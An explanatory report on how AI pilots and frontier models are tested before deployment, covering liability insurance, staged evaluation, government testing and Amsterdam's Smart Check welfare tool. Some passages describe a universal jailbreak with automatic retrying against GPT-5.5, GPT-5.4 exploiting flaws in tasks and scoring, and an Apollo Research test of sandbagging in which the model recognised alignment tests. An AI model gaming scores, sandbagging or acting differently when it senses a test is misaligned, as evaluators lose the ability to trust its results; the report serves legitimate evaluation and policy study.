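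Both sides cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust its mark. Weil points out that the certifier began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He thinks manufacturers' payments do little harm today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want serious tests. But AI often harms people who never bought it, such as claimants, who have no say in which fraud tool the department buys.

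Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would hire the evaluators and pay for harms the developer caused, and it could demand repairs as a condition of cover. Policies would run for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

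Sceptics doubt that insurers can price such a risk. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they could charge more to developers whose systems are hard to examine. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less optimistic, arguing that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers also sometimes charge too little to win business. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for. For those risks, he wants insurers to disclose their assessments, developers to share liability and the government to keep targeted oversight.

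Insurance would probably do little for the fraud pilot. An insurer worries about losses it could be made to pay for, and a claimant who goes a month without benefits is unlikely to sue. Insurance would work better for Utah's prescription renewals, where a wrongly renewed blood thinner could lead to a large claim. For government pilots, a common fund that assigns the tester looks more promising, and the Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for it.

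Weil wrote in July that California's bill had failed, but the legislature passed it in August and the governor signed it on 9 September. The final law addresses part of Weil's objection by dropping the liability shield. A court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. The company being assessed can still choose and pay its verifier.

### One version, one place, one period

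Even a test free of the supplier's influence covers only one version of a system, in certain places and over a certain period. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a finding shouldn't carry over automatically to a new version, workflow or group of users. It cites an average of about two months between leading developers' model releases, so the model behind the fraud tool could be out of date by the end of an eight-week pilot.

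A result can also become misleading when the tool stays the same but the share of fraudulent claims changes. Suppose an outside validator confirms that the fraud tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In the three pilot offices, where 40 of 2,000 claims were fraudulent, about one flag in four was correct. In a district with only 10 fraudulent claims in 2,000, the same tool would flag 8 of them and about 100 honest ones. Only about one flag in 13 would be correct, although both validated rates still held.

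In a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine*, Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should replace one-off validation on new data with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and all of these change over time. A model's success at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that it will work at another, and its failure there doesn't prove that it is useless elsewhere. The case for local validation is stronger for Epic's sepsis model, because Epic now advises hospitals to train it on their own patients, so each hospital may end up with a different version that nobody else has tested.

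Local validation is hard for small sites. With 50 cases and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a hospital could easily miss a serious decline. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Once doctors act on a model's warnings, the results also become harder to interpret, because when they prevent a patient's sepsis, the model's correct warning looks like a false alarm.

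The operator normally runs these local tests, so they are less independent than tests run by an outsider. The department could restore some of that independence by having a university write the scoring rules and choose the sample of claims for every office. Each office would run the test on its own claims every few months and after every update, and the university would rescore a random fifth of the results without warning.

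## How are frontier models tested from outside before wide release?

The developer of a frontier model knows much less about where its product will end up than the benefits department, which knows what its fraud tool is for, which offices use it and whom it can harm. Some developers therefore give a new model to a few chosen organisations before releasing it widely. This resembles a pilot because a limited group uses the model on real work while the developer decides what to do next.

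A limited release is least like a pilot when it comes to testing. A pilot normally has one operator, who holds the record of every case. In a limited release, each partner sees only its own use of the model, and usually only the developer can combine what they find. The model's uses are also open-ended, so a bank that spends a month using a new model to look for flaws in its software learns nothing about how the model would answer a teenager asking about an overdose. Developers also replace their models often, so the partners' experience may soon apply to an old one.

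### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their own software. Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, accepts in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that many people saw this as responsible, but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

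In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them, although a working exploit helps defenders see which flaws are urgent. The evidence was therefore stronger for the danger Anthropic had cited than for the benefit its partners were supposed to get.

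Epoch AI reviewed public evidence, so it could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the published results, but not whether Anthropic had withheld others. The partners could have helped by running an older model on the same code and counting the extra flaws that Mythos Preview found, but an organisation in a hurry to fix its software has little reason to do this.

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The partners' experience was probably still some evidence of the new model's hacking ability, but very little of whether those safeguards would stop a determined member of the public.

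### Three uses of an outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by other methods, or add expertise the developer lacks.

Outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings by rerunning its tests, reviewing the test design, or checking whether the results support its conclusions. OpenAI chose a design review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To learn how dangerous malicious users could make the model, OpenAI trained copies to be good at biological and cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results.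 OpenAI changed the training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the assessors' recommendations.

Assessors in a design review don't see the test run. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they can miss errors that appear only during the run, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was a form of confirmation, since it examined whether the evidence supported the claim of very low risk.

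Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its own methods. It found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. It also built software that reapplied the trick whenever the model refused. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the case to argue that a test should match what a real attacker would do. If the institute had only typed in a few hostile prompts, the safeguards would have looked stronger than they were.

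OpenAI gave outside biologists a version of its models that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the biologists tested it with scenarios they had devised themselves. They then scored how much the model would help experts like themselves and how much it would help novices. Experts can spot a wrong step in a laboratory procedure that a general tester would miss, but they have to imagine what a novice would do with the model's advice. A trial could measure how much the model helps novices directly, by giving them a harmless task of similar difficulty and letting only some of them use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it graded on safety had run this type of trial on the flagship model assessed.

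### What testers get

An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, covers models from 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

| | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, GPT-5** | Between 2 and 3 weeks | A version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, without filters | With OpenAI's approval; no approval needed for tests run independently on the released model |
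| **Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Between 3 and 5 weeks | The ordinary model, without filters | Google's staff rated the outputs and wrote the reports |
| **xAI, Grok 4** | More than 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters | After review by xAI, possibly with cuts |
| **Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Not stated | Versions from before the release | After review by Anthropic, possibly with cuts |

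The comparison found no information on external testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Longer access doesn't necessarily mean better testing. xAI reported the longest access of the four but didn't name its testers, so readers can't judge their competence or look up their findings. Google didn't name its testers either. Google's testers chose their own methods, but its staff decided how serious each finding was, and that judgment is a large part of the result.

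OpenAI has published parts of its contracts, so its terms are easier to examine. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval and does not limit the reasons for refusal to those two. OpenAI has since promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish.

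The timing of external tests also matters, because company staff may be the first large group to use a model, before outsiders have finished checking it. OpenAI finished its external tests of GPT-5 only after broad internal use had begun, and reviewers for the summer 2026 index noted the same practice. xAI said it had completed all of its external tests before broad internal use.

The reviewers concluded that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Their institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and they may be asking for more than most developers have ever offered. But their conclusion is consistent with the contracts, which let the developer decide who tests, for how long, and what the testers may publish before release.

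### How the set-up changes the score

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends that evaluators state what their test is meant to show and how they ran it. This matters because a model working through long tasks depends on a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. The same model may finish a task with one harness and fail with another.

Test results also depend on how much text the model is allowed to process. When the British institute raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a simulated hacking exercise, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator with a low limit would have underestimated the danger. Testers do face usage limits in practice, and Google's worked under caps on how fast they could query the model.

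Even a low success rate can be alarming if attempts are cheap. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, the expected cost is

$50 / 0.02 = $2,500,

which a criminal gang could easily afford.

Scores can also be too high. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first seemed to have a horizon of about 13 hours. METR's staff then read the successes and found that the model had achieved some by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

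Some problems show up only if testers can read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be careful with the reassuring scores.

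The playbook's advice is sound, but OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding software. In tests for dangerous abilities, this works against OpenAI, because a better harness makes the model look more dangerous. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models on coding. This could favor OpenAI, since its models may do better on its own software, as one did in Anthropic's February tests. Evaluators could reduce the problem by running every model on both Codex and another harness.

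### AI Assurance Levels

Even honest outside reviews can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor had to accept on the company's word.

| | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Much of the information the company provides; the findings are mainly about one system | Yes, this is the best of current practice | Baseline for all frontier developers |
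| **AAL-2** | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole | A goal for the near term | The most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | Less than at AAL-2 | No | Research and early trials |
| **AAL-4** | Nothing that could hide a significant deception by the company | No | Research, with trials after those of AAL-3 |

An auditor who is given two weeks to test a new model has to trust that the company will release the version tested, and that nobody has left a worrying result out of the company's documents. With the access Brundage and colleagues want for deeper audits, the auditor could compare those documents with training records and interview staff. That would catch a careless omission and make a deliberate one harder. But a company determined to deceive could still keep a second set of records, and nobody yet has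 a practical way to rule that out.

The scheme would stop a company from presenting a two-week test as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically if any of those conditions changes. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But they also call for an outside body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would make their work harder.

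### Government testing in the United States

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of frontier models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its limited release to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

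The government finished the framework by the start of August but has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models, which outsiders can't download, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the company has to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. If companies comply, these requirements partly address the problem at OpenAI, which let staff use a model widely before outsiders had finished testing it.

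The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could get a model early. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. If so, early access goes largely to existing customers, who may not be typical of later users.

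The public doesn't know the threshold for a covered model, what the tests measure, how the government reports results or who the trusted partners are. There are good reasons to keep the test questions from developers and attackers, but the need to keep the criteria for trusted partners secret is less clear. A hospital that wants early access to protect its systems can't find out whether it qualifies.

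The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. These centres could catch technical errors, but they would be less financially independent of the government than of the developers, because the Department of Defense pays for much of their work.

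Besides the framework, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway argues that the center isn't independent of industry, partly because it describes itself as companies' main point of contact in government. That seems too harsh a judgement of its tests, which may well be rigorous, but the agreements depend on the companies' consent.

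Developers may also find it hard to refuse. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. So the American system has some of the force of a legal requirement, but no published rules that a company could appeal to.

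Even a perfect score on the government's test would be of little use to the benefits department, because the test is about hacking and the department needs to know whether a model misreads payslips.

### Government testing in Britain

The AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023. Its tests cover risks including hacking, misuse in biology and chemistry, and models pursuing goals of their own. It publishes some of its results, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

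*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It is understandable that the US wants to test first, because a model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in US systems. But Britain's testers lost early access to an important model because of a foreign government's request.

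The Trump administration has since reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report. As of December 2026, developers can again choose to give the institute early access.

### Should outside testing be voluntary?

Developers have three serious arguments for keeping external testing voluntary. First, every outsider with access to an unreleased model could leak it or its secrets. Second, testing takes time, and delay can do harm. If Anthropic had waited a month before giving Mythos Preview to its partners, they would have started fixing their software a month later. Third, few organisations can test models well. The Frontier Model Forum, which argues much of this, adds that there are no agreed technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, so a law might require tests whose results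 nobody yet knows how to compare.

The security argument is the weakest of these. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to break into their networks. Testers can also work on the developer's premises, though this is less comfortable for them. The shortage of testers is a harder problem, because if a law required audits of every model tomorrow, companies would probably get many quick, superficial ones.

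The main argument for requiring outside tests is that the developers who most need checking can avoid it under a voluntary system. A company with a bad model can decline to be tested by METR or keep the result to itself. Competition adds to the problem, because a careful developer that waits three weeks for outside tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. People outside the industry also have good reason to want a say in how much testing is enough. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The breached companies had no part in deciding how much testing was enough.

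A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for the most serious risks, and must give them enough time, information and access. The developer is exempt if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. A regulator could guard against that by asking to see the offers.

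On balance, the most capable models should be required to undergo outside testing before wide release, but not necessarily before a limited one. A limited release could let defenders start work while the testing is under way. About two months passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, much longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI gave its testers for GPT-5. Testers would need the version and safeguards that the public will get, and enough time to repeat their tests if the developer changes either. They should also be free to publish their findings when the model comes out. For now, the requirement should apply only to the few leading developers, because there aren't enough good testers for the rest.

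## What evidence should be expected at each stage before full deployment?

Frontier AI developers usually fit external testing into a few weeks before release. A pilot in a hospital or government office can instead expand in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the previous one. Medicine, education and weapons procurement already work this way, though they differ on who should do the testing.

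### Three systems that test in stages

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the first live use of AI that helps clinicians make decisions. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped write it, and it covers clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for a larger trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes separate checklists for that larger trial, SPIRIT-AI for its plan and CONSORT-AI for its results. These are rules about reporting, so a developer could follow them while testing its own system.

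The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds trials of teaching programmes, is stricter. Developers assess a new programme themselves only while they are still designing it. Independent evaluators take over at the pilot, which runs in 10 to 20 schools or nurseries and tests whether the programme is practical and shows promise. An efficacy trial follows in 50 to 100 schools or nurseries. According to EEF's *Evaluation glossary*, the developer stays closely involved in delivery during the efficacy trial, while the later effectiveness trial tests the programme under real-world conditions. By this definition, an AI pilot with the supplier's engineers working on site is only an efficacy trial.

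EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) describes a competition to select the evaluator, so the developer doesn't make the choice. At least two of the charity's staff score each bid. The winning evaluator publishes a plan and can't change the design without the charity's agreement. To move beyond an efficacy trial, a programme should give pupils at least one extra month's progress on the primary outcome, at an acceptable cost and without leaving poorer pupils worse off. If a result is promising but too weak to interpret, the charity may repeat the trial at the same stage.

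American law separates testers from developers most sharply for weapons. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon system can't go beyond low-rate production, the first small batches, until the military has completed operational tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan and its funding in writing. The contractor's employees can take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. Computer simulations and studies of the design documents don't count as operational tests on their own. The National Academies report that the Pentagon told the armed services to give this work to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. AI pilots often lack this independence from users, because the operator that will use the system also tests it.

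The weapons law has gaps. The programme pays for its own tests. The director must report before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. Oversight also depends on having enough staff. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a watchdog's finding that workforce cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public testing reports.

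All three systems collect separate evidence from real use, starting on a small scale. Under both the charity's system and the weapons law, someone other than the developer also runs the test before the most expensive step. The charity makes this change much earlier, which is a better model for an AI pilot that could hurt claimants or patients.

### A set of stages for AI pilots

The table below adapts these ideas to AI. It synthesizes the evidence in this and earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted it. Official guidance often doesn't specify who should do the testing. The Australian Government's *Appendix 2*, for example, calls for evaluation throughout the move from proof of concept to full deployment without saying by whom. "High stakes" means a credible risk of serious harm to someone outside the team, which the five questions about stakes help to identify. The two tester columns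 show the least independent tester that is acceptable.

| Stage | Question to answer | Tester: low stakes | Tester: high stakes | Evidence due | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline testing** | Does the system handle known cases correctly? | The team that built it | A separate team, using a hidden test set from the operator | Errors by type of case; number of versions tried | It misses the pass mark, or makes a dangerous error that nobody can explain |
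| **Silent running** | Does it work on today's cases, and as well as staff do? | The team that built it | The operator, with an external check before anyone acts on an output | Results for the system and for staff, including on a random sample | It does worse than staff, overall or for one group |
| **Limited live pilot** | What do people do with the outputs, and does anyone get hurt? | A separate team | An external tester | A review of every output; follow-up of the people affected | It causes a serious harm, or reviewers miss obvious errors |
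| **Expanded pilot** | Does it improve the primary outcome? | A separate team that reports to whoever decides on the launch | An external tester whom the developer neither chooses nor pays directly | A comparison with offices that don't have the system | The outcome doesn't improve, or one group is worse off |
| **Full deployment** | Does it keep working? | The operator | The operator, with an outsider rescoring a sample | Repeated local tests; reports of harm; a record of versions | Results fall below the pass mark, or the supplier changes the version without tests |

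The external check comes at the end of silent running, the last point before a bad system could hurt anyone. A low-stakes tool can skip silent running if its users will notice and correct its mistakes. A system that is stopped can resume only after someone outside the project team is satisfied that the cause is known and fixed.

The British government's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests ending a test phase with a recommendation to deploy, to deploy with conditions, or to do more work. Deploying with conditions is useful but easy to abuse, because a team can put off meeting the conditions until some point after the launch. If the condition is "improve accuracy for self-employed claimants", the team should meet it before the tool handles a self-employed person's claim.

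### Silent running and random sampling, step by step

For the fraud tool, silent running would go like this:

1. The department locks the version and writes down the pass marks.
2. The tool scores each new claim as it arrives, using only the information available at that moment. Otherwise it could benefit from clues that staff add later, as Epic's sepsis model did.
3. The software stores the scores where caseworkers and investigators can't see them. The offices handle every claim as usual.
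4. Once the outcomes are known, a tester compares them with the stored scores.

The gap in the department's fraud records makes the last step harder, because a flag on a fraudulent claim that nobody investigated will look like a false alarm.

Random sampling avoids this. Before any pilot, the department picks, say, 100 claims by lottery and investigates them all, so the tool has no influence on who gets investigated. It then asks other investigators, who don't know the results, which of the 100 they would have chosen, and checks which ones the tool would have flagged. This shows how many frauds each method would have caught and how many honest people it would have bothered.

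The argument for checking a random sample of cases is strongest in public bodies. Their records reflect past suspicion as well as past fraud. If people in one district report their neighbours more often, investigators will find more fraud there, and a tool that learns from the records will send investigators back to that district. A random sample gives a fairer estimate of how common fraud is in each district. It also tests the current process, which may be no better than the tool. Because claimants can't use another welfare office, the department has a particular duty to find the tool's faults before it affects them.

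The department will catch less fraud during the exercise if its investigators' hunches are better than chance. Investigators may also try less hard on a claim they know was chosen at random, and honest claimants may find the interview stressful. Checking files without contacting anyone is less stressful for claimants, but it will miss some fraud.

Fraud is also rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 100 random claims will contain about two frauds, which is too few for a useful comparison. The department would learn more from the same effort if staff checked every flagged claim, without consequences for the claimants, and a random sample of the others. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 130 of 2,000 claims and missed 8 frauds among the remaining 1,870. A random sample of 200 from those 1,870 would contain fewer than one of the missed frauds on average, and about 40% of the time it would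 contain none, so the department needs to know how much it can conclude when a sample turns up no fraud.

### What a run without harm can show

Suppose a system causes serious harm in a proportion *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

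For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| **250** | 1.2% |
| **1,250** | 0.24% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |
| **30,000** | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The same formula works for missed frauds. If the department finds none in its sample of 200, up to 1.5% of the unflagged claims could still be fraudulent, which is about 28 of the 1,870. The tool caught 32 frauds, which could be all of them or only slightly more than half.

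The first two rows match the points where Utah's prescription pilot relaxes its review, first to later checks and then to sampling. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or 12 of the next 1,000 patients. If none of the first 1,250 did, it could still be 0.24%, or 120 of the next 50,000.

This is a good argument for expanding in small steps. If nobody has come to harm in *n* cases and the next stage is *k* times as large, the expected number of harms in that stage could be as high as

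(3/n) × kn = 3k.

On this pessimistic assumption, a stage four times as large puts about 12 people at risk, and one 200 times as large puts about 600. The charity's step from 10–20 schools to 50–100 is about a fivefold increase.

The formula also assumes that the operator learns of every harm. If the operator learns of only half, the limit doubles, so having no reported harms among 250 patients rules out only rates above 2.4%. With full reporting, a single serious harm raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 patients.

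In Utah's first phase, physicians review every renewal, so a clean record shows the safety of the AI and the physician together. Once the state moves to sampling, the renewals outside the sample depend on the AI alone. To learn how safe the AI is by itself, the state would have to count the dangerous renewals that physicians blocked. It should decide what rate of those it can accept before it relaxes the review. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, physicians need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

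Sampling also makes faults harder to spot. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the service handles 1,000 a month. Physicians who read them all have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one dangerous renewal in a month. If they read a random 5%, the chance is about 5%.

High agreement with reviewers can't replace any of this, because agreement doesn't measure harm. Suppose physicians agree with the AI on 990 of 1,000 renewals and disagree on the other ten only about whether to supply 60 or 90 days of tablets. If two of the 990 patients are hospitalised because of an illness they hadn't mentioned, agreement is 99% and the rate of serious harm is 0.2%.

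Agreement is still worth tracking because it is easy to measure and a sudden drop is a useful warning. To test the reviewers, the operator can also insert some outputs with known errors and block them before they reach anyone. If reviewers approve half of these outputs, their agreement with the system is very weak evidence that its outputs are correct.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Staged testing led Amsterdam to end Smart Check, a system for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city was both its developer and its operator. It gave the code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, which analysed the model and published the results.

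Caseworkers normally do this first screening. They send doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Smart Check would score each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, called for an end to it.

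The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, and any pass mark for fairness requires choosing a measure in advance.

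The developers then reweighted the training data so that problems in applications from non-Western nationals counted less and problems in applications from Western nationals counted more. The gap almost disappeared. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, reported that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated most groups more equally.

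The live pilot, in mid-2023, contradicted both claims. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. The bias also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

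The reversed bias is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the model had wrongly flagged, for example, 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, the difference could be due to chance. The failure to reduce investigations is a stronger reason for stopping, although Lighthouse Reports suggests a simple cause. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model's threshold was probably too low. A random sample of applications could have revealed this mismatch before the pilot.

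A higher threshold might have fixed that problem, but the city would then have had to test a new version, and it was right not to continue testing on real applicants. The accounts also disagree about whether the pilot had a proper comparison. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare the model with.

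Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process with its own biases. That is a fair criticism of the return to that process, but not of the decision to stop using a tool that hadn't proved any better.

The outside analysis was useful too, because it found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how the journalists did this without seeing any personal data. They wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the applicants' records and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the benefits department could use the same method to let a university test the fraud tool without handing over any claims.

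### Changes that should send a system back

Amsterdam changed its model after the first check. Neither account describes a second trial run before the live pilot, using new applications and with no consequences for the applicants. Such a run might have exposed the problems before anyone faced an investigation.

A new model version should go back to offline testing and then silent running. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* calls for retesting after new data, a new model release or a change to the pipeline, but doesn't specify how much testing to repeat. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the experts behind DECIDE-AI couldn't agree on whether to allow changes during an evaluation, because changes can make the results harder to interpret.

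A tool whose supplier releases a new model every two months might never finish its pilot if every update meant starting again. To save time, the department could run the old and new versions on 1,000 stored claims that the supplier has never seen. If the decisions differ on 40 claims, caseworkers need to judge only those 40 to find out which version is better. If none differ, the 3/*n* rule suggests that the update changes fewer than 0.3% of decisions on similar claims, and a week or two of silent running may be enough. For a high-stakes system, the external tester should run the comparison.

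A system that moves to a new site should go back to silent running, even if the version is the same. That run can serve as the first of the site's repeated local tests.

When a tool is extended to a new group, the stage it should return to depends on whether that group will use the tool or submit the claims it handles. If trainees start using a tool that experienced caseworkers tested, the department should return to a limited live pilot with a review of every output, because silent running can't show whether trainees notice the tool's mistakes. If the tool starts handling claims from a new group, such as self-employed people, it should go back to offline testing on their past claims, followed by silent running on new ones.

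Changing how a system's outputs are used matters as much as changing its software. If investigators have only used the fraud tool's flags as advice, the tool needs external validation and a new limited pilot before its flags can stop payments.

Some updates can't wait for testing, such as a fix for a security hole that exposes claimants' bank details. The department should install the fix straight away, but have staff check every output until the tests are finished, or go back to working without the tool.
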